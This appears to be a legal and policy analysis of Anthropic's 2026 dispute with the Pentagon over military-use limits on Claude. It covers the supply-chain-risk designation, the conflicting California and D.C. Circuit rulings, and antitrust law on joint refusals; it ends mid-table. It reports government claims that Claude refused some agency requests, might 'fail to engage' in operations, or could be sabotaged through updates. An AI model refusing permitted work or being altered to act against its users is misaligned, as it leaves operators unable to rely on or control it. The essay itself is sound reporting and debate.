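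Even the proposed statement would have defended only Anthropic's freedom to refuse. Asked whether Google and OpenAI should take the same stand, Russell said that seemed to be "up to them." Much of Anthropic's support was limited in the same way. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote to the Pentagon with concerns about the designation. These three companies objected to the government punishing a supplier for refusing, but they still accepted lawful-use terms and sold to it.

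Dean left Google in August to found a startup, the same week Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Turner credits Dean with honoring his 2018 pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. Turner knows of only one other person who left because of the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android.

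### The other suppliers and the customers

The May 1 agreements cleared eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026) calls all eight "frontier" AI companies, although several mainly supply chips or servers. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's, and that Anthropic was the only AI lab to refuse them.

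Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, called the agreements a "counterstatement" to Anthropic in which the biggest technology companies backed the armed forces "for all lawful use cases." He said the Pentagon would never again rely on one AI provider. The contracts remain mostly secret. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Senator Warren's office, July 2, 2026), lawmakers complained that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public how it used these tools.

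Consumers responded to Anthropic's refusal by downloading Claude, which rose for a time to first place among free apps in Apple's App Store. Public anger at OpenAI's deal led the company to rewrite it within days. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached about $19 billion in early March, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier, but the consumer reaction probably explains little of that growth, since about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. But some government agencies, including the State Department, began switching from Anthropic to OpenAI.

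Public support also made it harder for Anthropic to back down. Some investors thought Amodei had handled the negotiations badly, but one person briefed on the matter told Reuters that he could no longer give in without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance.

### When a boycott could have formed

The best opportunity for a joint refusal was between the January memo and the night of February 27. Claude was the only model of its kind on classified networks, and OpenAI and Google were still undecided. xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms by February 19, so a complete boycott was impossible by then. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had refused together, the Pentagon would have had to rely on Grok, which was not yet ready for classified work. Mowshowitz wrote in early March that neither xAI's model nor OpenAI's was ready, and American forces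 were then using Claude extensively in the war on Iran.

A joint refusal would have given the developers a strong bargaining position. If the accounts of the last talks are accurate, the Pentagon had already conceded most of what Anthropic wanted, and the remaining dispute was over purchased data. If three developers had refused to analyze that data, they might have won the point. But the Pentagon could also have invoked the Defense Production Act, and no one knows how many companies would have resisted a legal order.

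Google could do much less once OpenAI signed. Turner thinks Google might have brought the three companies together by showing independence early, but he concedes that xAI would still have supplied the Pentagon. By April, a refusal from Google would have left the Pentagon with two developers on contract and several more in negotiations.

Anthropic had never wanted to leave the military without AI. On March 5, Amodei promised that the company would keep supplying Claude to the Pentagon at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, until the move to other suppliers was complete, as long as the government allowed it.

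## How the US government answered the refusal: blacklisting and the courts

President Trump told every federal agency to drop Claude, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic and labeled the company a danger to national security. The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic by the night of February 27 and could have let the company's contract lapse instead. Anthropic sued, and two federal courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully.

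### From threats to a blacklist

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" when he met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's worries "understandable," but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He threatened that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by that Friday's deadline, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

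He never used the act, and Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by Friday. In court, Lin agreed with Amodei that the threat contradicted the designation.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

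A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." In a March decision, excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin wrote that a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude, for example, could no longer be a defense contractor. The AI companies had failed to form a boycott of the Pentagon, but Lin later called Hegseth's order a secondary boycott of Anthropic, which means pressure on third parties to stop dealing with it.

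Agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration removed Claude from the AI service it runs for other agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no role in weapons or surveillance, also ended all use of Anthropic's products.

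The formal notices reached Anthropic on March 4. The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon also canceled its contracts with Anthropic. But government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and she attributed this to the preliminary injunction she had issued on March 26.

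With other suppliers, the Pentagon relied on the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth had ordered into its AI contracts in January. Google and others accepted versions of it that spring, after seeing the government blacklist the company that refused.

### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws at once. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks through a globalized technology industry. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Lin's March decision, the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

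| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | Agencies' information technology |
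| Steps before a designation | Consult officials, find in writing that nothing less intrusive will do, and explain this to Congress | Notify the supplier, hear its answer, and make a similar written finding; in an emergency, notice can come later |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, 2 to 1 |
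| Status in late November | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was also its negotiator with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its terms, questioned one use of Claude, and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

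### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She read the 2010 law as a defense against hidden sabotage. The text refers to an adversary, and a Senate report on the law discusses counterfeit parts and malicious code. Anthropic, by contrast, had argued openly about contract terms. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms."

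The government's technical case against Anthropic had also become much weaker. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, left this out. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what the military asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing only that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version.

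The Pentagon also broke its own rules. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without criticizing it publicly. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years and had given the company a Top Secret clearance during that time. The Pentagon raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the dispute reached the press. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology at length in their posts. On March 4, a day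 after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

That email is the hardest evidence for the government to explain. In his memo two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat. In April, White House officials also discussed how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

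Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but struck down the additional punishments, including Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that no law authorized that ban, though they had refused to agree to an order blocking it.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war.

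In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. The argument was mostly about the word "manipulate," which Anthropic said must refer to something hostile because it comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously." Katsas took it in the ordinary sense of arranging or controlling something, so on his reading Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. The conservative outlet RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling this a "certainty" and saying he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions."

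Katsas cited two kinds of incident to show that the risk was practical. Claude had refused some requests from government users, including staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. RedState identifies that operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage."

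Lin had examined the same incidents and found little cause for concern. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the Venezuelan case, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the operation. Nobody tried to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

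The two courts seem to disagree about what Anthropic can do. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training." Lin had found that its limits on Pentagon work were purely contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing them. Both can be partly right. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use, but the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply an altered update. The Pentagon would still have to test and approve that update before installing it.

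Katsas said the two rulings could coexist because only the 2010 law requires an adversary. This explains why the courts reached different results on the statutes, but not why they disagreed about the Constitution when judging the same few days in February and March. Lin concluded that the government had punished speech. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had reacted to a rejected contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept dealing with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. Lin found no emergency that excused acting before hearing from the company, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly and could hear objections later.

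The majority also accepted that no milder measure would have been enough. Anthropic argued that ending the company's contracts would have protected the Pentagon without labeling it a threat. According to The National Law Review, the judges thought giving the same reasons for an ordinary termination would have been just as damaging. They accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

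Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "spectacular overreach," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, Congress passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She did not think an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product was such a threat. She warned that a contractor with unpopular terms would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

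Her warning is plausible. The National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, the government could designate an online software company because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or an app developer because it can push updates. OpenAI's classifiers would seem to fit the majority's definition of manipulation too. The Pentagon agreed to them, but the definition does not depend on the customer's consent.

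### The petition for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or the full court. The company argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor," according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also objects that the majority excused Hegseth's procedural lapses on the ground that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed his decision. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

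On November 18, the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, saying that it raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept, because contractors' lawyers read the decision as covering standard features of commercial software. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote.

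Until it does, Pentagon contractors have to keep Claude out of their work on Pentagon contracts. Other agencies may still use it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses too. It is unclear whether the ban covers uses such as an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether. Hegseth's ban on all business with the company was illegal, but this caution could have a little of the same effect.

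### Who should decide

The government's main argument is that voters can hold a president, but not a software company, accountable for how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." Katsas similarly wrote that it is for the president and the secretary of war to balance the technology's risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

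The government's other argument is about reliability. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If his account is accurate, it is the government's best evidence, because commanders would not want to depend on such a call. Lin noted that Anthropic was offering to make exceptions, and that nothing else in the record showed it seeking a role in operational decisions. The government also worried that a model trained on general principles might refuse a task nobody had foreseen, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. But the government had conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

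Anthropic argues that it never hid its terms and that the Pentagon was free to leave if it could no longer accept them. In May, its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that a government that doesn't trust Claude can simply stop buying it. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government, replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Yet the Pentagon, in the middle of a war, had given itself six months to stop using Claude.

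The government can answer Dunbar that ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from the products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. But Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules could handle subcontractors and that Michael's memo had not raised the problem.

I think the democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to set its own terms and buy from someone else. Anthropic never contested the Pentagon's right to do that, and Lin upheld it. The argument is a much weaker reason to stop a housing agency from using Claude or to tell private companies whom they may trade with. Anthropic's openness is a better defense against the charge of sabotage than against the complaint about reliability, since a commander whose system refuses a request is no better off because the supplier warned that it might.

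Congress, which is also elected, could settle the matter by writing either red line into law, but it does not seem to have done so. Such a law would have made the company's limits largely unnecessary, yet in November the company and the government were still fighting in court over the consequences of those limits. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on Pentagon AI, but that bill concerns how large suppliers report incidents.

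### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Anthropic made this forecast in a lawsuit in which it needed to show serious harm. Lin's injunction suspended the widest measures after four weeks, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right.

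The losses Anthropic documented were much smaller. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and several law firms suggested that defense contractors reconsider their dealings with it. The Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, roughly half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early March.

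The D.C. Circuit noted reports that the company's valuation had passed $900 billion since the Pentagon excluded it, and government lawyers cited its revenue growth in the spring to argue that the label had done no harm. Lin gave that growth little weight because by then she had blocked most of the measures. The growth also doesn't show that the refusal helped the company commercially, since nobody has published an estimate of how many business customers chose Claude because of the dispute.

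### What the rest of the industry did

The technology industry eventually acted together by filing legal briefs. In March, four trade associations (TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council) jointly asked the D.C. Circuit for permission to support Anthropic, and they filed a longer brief in April. In the California case, trade associations reported "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray." To keep their Pentagon contracts, their members had to rebuild products that contained Anthropic's technology, and they feared that the government could blacklist them too without a hearing.

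Employees of OpenAI and Google filed their own brief on March 13, two weeks after OpenAI signed with the Pentagon. In a brief to Lin, 38 people working at major AI companies argued that the punishment would discourage experts from publicly debating the dangers of AI.

The D.C. Circuit lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Rozenshtein also filed one.

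As with the Information Technology Industry Council's letter to the Pentagon, member companies did not have to refuse anything to take part. They had an interest in the case because any of them might one day want to hold out for a contract term. But defending Anthropic's right to refuse required almost no sacrifice from them, and the Pentagon could keep buying from them while the judges considered the briefs.

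## Antitrust law: when a joint refusal is illegal

The trade associations that backed Anthropic in court ran no antitrust risk, because American law lets competitors petition judges, legislators and officials together. Jointly refusing to sell to the government carries much more risk. In the closest precedent, about 100 defense lawyers in Washington, D.C., jointly refused work and won concessions from the city government in 15 days, but then lost to the FTC at the Supreme Court.

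### The Washington lawyers' boycott

Court-appointed lawyers represented poor defendants in about 25,000 criminal cases in Washington in 1982. Public defenders handled most of the serious felonies, and private lawyers took the other cases, about 85 percent of the total. More than 1,200 lawyers had registered for this work, but about 100 regulars did most of it and earned almost all their income from it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). The city paid the private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work, the same as in 1970.

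The regulars lobbied for about a year before they refused any cases. Nearly everyone they approached sympathized, including the mayor, but the city said it had no money. A law school dean advised them to do "something dramatic to attract attention," according to the D.C. Circuit's earlier ruling in the same dispute, *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988). In August 1983, most of the regulars signed a petition saying they would take no new cases "unless we are granted a substantial increase in our hourly rate." They wanted $55 an hour in court and $45 for other work.

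About 90 percent of the regulars stopped taking cases on September 6. They picketed, handed out press kits, and urged 40 law firms not to step in. Some firms sent volunteers anyway, but too few, partly because of what an FTC administrative judge later called their "universal distaste for criminal law." On September 15, the public defenders warned the mayor that they could not cope. He met the boycott's leaders that evening, and on September 20 the city council unanimously raised the rate to $35 an hour. The mayor also promised to support a later bill with the rates the lawyers had asked for. The lawyers went back to work the next day. Washington's courts had almost no other lawyers to turn to, whereas New York's police had plenty of other gun suppliers in 2013.

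The FTC then charged the lawyers' association and four of its officers with conspiring to fix prices and conduct a boycott. The administrative judge rejected their defenses but dismissed the case. He found "no harm done" because almost everyone in the city's justice system thought the old rates were too low. The FTC's commissioners overruled him. They put the cost of the raise at $4 million to $5 million a year, about as much as the whole program had cost in 1982, and found that the old rates had attracted enough lawyers.

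The D.C. Circuit accepted that the boycott was a classic restraint of trade. But because the boycott also carried a political message, the court sent the case back to the FTC for proof that the lawyers had significant market power. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling in January 1990. All nine justices agreed that the boycott restrained trade unlawfully and that seeking new legislation did not excuse it. Six of them also held that the First Amendment did not protect it and that the FTC did not need to prove market power.

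Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low, that higher fees had bought poor defendants better lawyers, and that the city would not have paid more without the boycott. He thought none of this mattered, because judges should not decide whether a price-fixing agreement is good for society. He compared the rule to a speed limit, which applies even to a driver who hurts no one on an empty street, because every speeder poses some threat. He also rejected an exception for the boycott's political message. Every joint refusal to deal expresses something, he reasoned, so an exception for expressive boycotts would leave "a gaping hole in the fabric" of antitrust law.

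The FTC's order prohibited the lawyers from starting another such boycott and required the association to tell its members about the decision, but it did not reverse the raise. A boycott can therefore achieve its goal and still be illegal. Others have held boycotts since the ruling. In Massachusetts, private lawyers doing the same kind of work stopped taking cases in one county in 2004 and won a raise of $20 an hour, according to the Worcester Business Journal. Law360 reports that lawyers around Boston also stopped taking cases in 2025, when district court work paid $65 an hour.

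### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how this applies to AI developers that want to cooperate. There is no violation without an agreement, but the agreement does not have to be in writing, and the Justice Department treats it as the offense whether or not anyone carries it out. If Altman and Amodei had promised each other on February 26 to hold out together, the promise could have been illegal even though OpenAI broke it by signing the next night.

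Companies can behave alike without having agreed to do so. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for doing so. A company may legally watch its rivals and copy them. This protected IBM, Amazon and Microsoft when they announced limits on facial recognition sales within days of one another in June 2020.

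To infer a secret agreement, courts look for evidence beyond similar behavior, such as private meetings or a decision that would have made no commercial sense for a company acting alone. A refusal therefore attracts more suspicion when the company gives up more revenue. A drug maker that gave up a few small orders from prisons had obvious reasons to do so on its own. If several AI developers had turned down Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in the same week, an investigator would have had reason to check their executives' messages for signs of an agreement.

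Once there is an agreement, a court chooses between two tests. Under the per se rule, it condemns an agreement because of its type, without considering the companies' justifications. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall under this rule. Under the rule of reason, which courts apply in most cases, the challenger must show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market, and the companies can respond that it makes the market work better. Defendants usually win under the rule of reason and almost never under the per se rule, so much of the litigation is over which test applies.

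It is unusually hard to predict which test a court will apply to a group boycott. Orrick calls the per se rule against group boycotts the most confused area of antitrust doctrine. The Supreme Court applied the rule in 1941 to dress manufacturers who had organized a boycott to stop the copying of their designs, and in 1959 to appliance makers that had stopped supplying a small San Francisco store at the urging of a larger one. In both cases, the boycott was meant to shut out a competitor of at least one participant. The AI companies would not have been trying to shut out a competitor, so a court might apply the more lenient test.

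The AI companies might lose even under the gentler test. In 1986, the Supreme Court applied it to dentists in Indiana who had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurance companies. The dentists argued that insurers could not judge treatment from X-rays alone and that patients would suffer. They had refused a condition of doing business, as the AI companies would have, and had not asked for higher fees. The Court still ruled against them, because customers were entitled to decide what they wanted to buy.

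### Politics and safety as defenses

Boycotters accused of breaking antitrust law have a few defenses, most of which come from cases that the trial lawyers relied on without success.

The oldest protects joint petitioning and is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the earlier case, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt competing trucking companies. The Court held that competitors may lobby together even if their only aim is to damage a rival. The trial lawyers also wanted legislation and got it, but in their case, the FTC wrote, "The restraint was on the government, not by the government." Their refusal hurt the city immediately, whereas the railroads' campaign could hurt truckers only if a legislature acted on it.

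Under this distinction, it would almost certainly be legal for AI companies to jointly ask Congress to prohibit the military from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, even if their only motive were to stop xAI from undercutting them. It would be illegal for them to jointly withhold their models until Congress agreed.

The trial lawyers also cited *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, had boycotted white merchants to win equal treatment, and some merchants sued to recover their losses. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott. In 1990, Stevens said the lawyers' case differed in a "decisive respect" because the residents had "sought no special advantage for themselves," whereas the lawyers wanted higher pay. He added that *Claiborne*'s reasoning does not cover competitors who "stand to profit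 financially from a lessening of competition in the boycotted market."

In *Missouri v. National Organization for Women* (1980), a federal appeals court had already protected another political boycott. The women's group had persuaded organizations not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Missouri's hotels and restaurants lost business, and the state sued under the Sherman Act. The court ruled for the group because it was trying to influence legislation. The decision is of limited help to AI companies because the boycotters were customers, did not compete as sellers with Missouri's hotels or with one another, and would not have made any money from the amendment. Bona Law, an antitrust firm, summarizes the case law as limiting boycott claims to commercially motivated conduct, but AI developers selling to the Pentagon would have trouble separating their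 moral motives from their commercial ones.

A labor law case is less encouraging. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo. They wanted no money, and their cause was popular. In 1982, the year of *Claiborne*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that their refusal was an illegal secondary boycott because it hurt an importer who had no part in the dispute. The Court also held that the First Amendment did not protect the refusal. The case is only a partial match, because the AI companies would have been refusing the customer they objected to. But it shows that political motives alone do not make a supplier's refusal lawful.

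Safety is the defense AI companies would most want to use, but the Supreme Court largely ruled it out in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees before a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and eventually to collapsing buildings. Without disputing that bad engineering is dangerous, the Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so an industry cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The FTC relied on this case when the trial lawyers claimed that better pay would mean better legal representation.

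AI companies could still argue that their agreement promotes competition, or rely on a 1993 ruling that Orrick cites. In that case, several leading universities had agreed to match their financial aid offers to any student admitted by more than one of them. A federal appeals court held that the universities could defend the agreement under the rule of reason by showing that it widened access to higher education. Orrick concludes that courts cannot simply dismiss social benefits, especially when the participants gain nothing financially from suppressing competition. These arguments help AI companies only if they first avoid the per se rule.

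No Supreme Court decision covers competitors who jointly refuse a government customer for reasons of conscience and ask for no money. The lawyers in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* wanted higher fees, and the Port Gibson residents in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* were not competitors. A lawyer advising an AI company would have to guess which difference a court would consider more important.

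### The law firms targeted in 2025

Law firms faced this uncertainty in 2025, when President Trump issued executive orders against firms whose past clients, lawyers or diversity policies he objected to. The orders threatened to bar their lawyers from federal buildings, revoke their security clearances, and stop the firms from doing business with the government.

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and by April they were all winning, according to *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*. Paul Weiss instead promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and the White House rescinded its order against the firm. Skadden, Milbank and Willkie Farr made similar deals. About 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, according to KOB's *About 500 law firms sign brief challenging Trump’s executive orders*, but only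 about ten of the 100 largest did.

In *Why Coordinated Resistance by Law Firms*, law professors Amar and Mazzone (2025) explain the settlements as a collective action problem. Rival firms were reportedly trying to take clients from Paul Weiss, because companies that need government approval for a merger want lawyers the government likes. Each firm was better off settling quickly, but all of them would have been better off if none had. The professors argue that the firms could lawfully have agreed not to settle.

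They rely on two defenses. The first is that the legal protection for joint petitioning should cover the firms, because they would have been seeking a court ruling against the orders or a political retreat. The Supreme Court has treated lawsuits as a form of petitioning since the civil rights era. The second defense compares the firms to the residents of Port Gibson, since both were demanding only treatment the Constitution entitled them to. They also argue that a pledge would have suppressed only opportunistic poaching that illegal retaliation had made possible, not legitimate competition.

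The 1990 ruling supports part of this argument. Firms that sued together or signed the same brief were clearly safe. Unlike the trial lawyers, the firms were not seeking higher fees from the government. The judges who had heard the cases agreed that the orders were probably unconstitutional, so the firms were asking for something they already had a right to.

The promise not to settle is harder to defend. Amar and Mazzone say it would work because "no other firm could hold itself out as being different." That is an agreement among competitors to stop competing in one way, and the firms would have gained financially by keeping their clients. Stevens's opinion denies protection to competitors who profit from reduced competition, and he did not ask whether the competition was admirable. The promise would also have denied clients a choice, since one with a pending merger might have wanted a firm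 that had settled with the White House. If the firms had also promised not to accept one another's clients, they would have been dividing up customers, which is usually illegal per se.

Amar and Mazzone say they are not antitrust scholars. Eleanor Fox, an antitrust scholar, thinks the firms should have resisted together at once, but that doing so would have risked breaking antitrust law. In ProMarket's *Collective Action and the Lawyers* (2025), she looks for ways to reduce that risk and argues that the law should leave more room for joint political action. Her argument suggests that the existing exceptions are narrower than Amar and Mazzone believe.

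After February 27, Anthropic was in a similar position to the targeted firms, because the government had blacklisted it and it could claim that this violated its constitutional rights. A pact among AI companies before that date would have been harder to justify, because no supplier has a constitutional right to a particular contract term and the Pentagon was free to prefer a company that offered better terms.

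### Three ways for AI companies to hold a common line

The case law gives different answers depending on how the companies coordinate.

**Separate red lines.** Each company could publish the uses it forbids and decide on its own whether to sell without those limits. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in a similar arrangement for pausing the development of dangerous models, in which every developer decides for itself under public pressure. The companies can read one another's announcements. They can also adopt identical limits, as long as each would keep its own if the others dropped theirs.

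The legal risk comes from what companies say about one another. An executive who announces "we will refuse if our competitors do" is inviting an agreement, and a rival who publicly accepts may have completed one. Altman avoided this in February by not making OpenAI's decision depend on Anthropic's. The employees' open letter asked the companies' leaders to "stand together." The employees were free to ask, but the leaders would have taken a risk by answering one another.

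The companies could write a model clause on surveillance and autonomous weapons through a standards body, and each could then offer it to the Pentagon. This would involve an agreement, at least on the wording. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law, gives joint research ventures and standards bodies some protection by guaranteeing them the rule of reason and, if they notify the government, limiting damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount.

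The protection covers the standards body but not the participating companies, and the body must be open to others, balance different interests, and allow appeals. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would probably have to admit outsiders before it qualified. Military buyers and companies that accept any lawful use would have a good claim to join, and they could vote the clause down.

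Companies cannot get around this by controlling the vote. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled against makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. They had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. State and local governments routinely adopted that code as law, but the Court refused to treat the scheme as lobbying.

A model contract clause would probably survive an antitrust challenge if each company remained free to sell without it. The Pentagon could negotiate over one text, and each company could cite it when explaining its own terms. But if the companies required one another to use the clause, they would be agreeing not to sell on any other terms, even if they called it a model.

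The companies could make a **joint pledge** that none would sign unless the Pentagon accepted the red lines for all of them. This is the only design that prevents a company from losing the contract to a less scrupulous rival, and the most likely to be illegal. It has the same structure as the trial lawyers' petition, with red lines in place of an hourly rate. Felstead thinks that a contract among AI developers to pause their work would run a considerable risk of being condemned as per se illegal because it limits output. An agreement to withhold models from one customer also limits output.

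The companies' best reply would be that they were not seeking money and had offered to sell their products for all but two uses. A court that accepted this might apply the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court did in FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists. The companies would then have to show that their refusal benefited competition in some way, and they could not do so just by arguing that an unrestrained market would produce dangerous weapons.

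| | Separate red lines | Common contract terms | Joint pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
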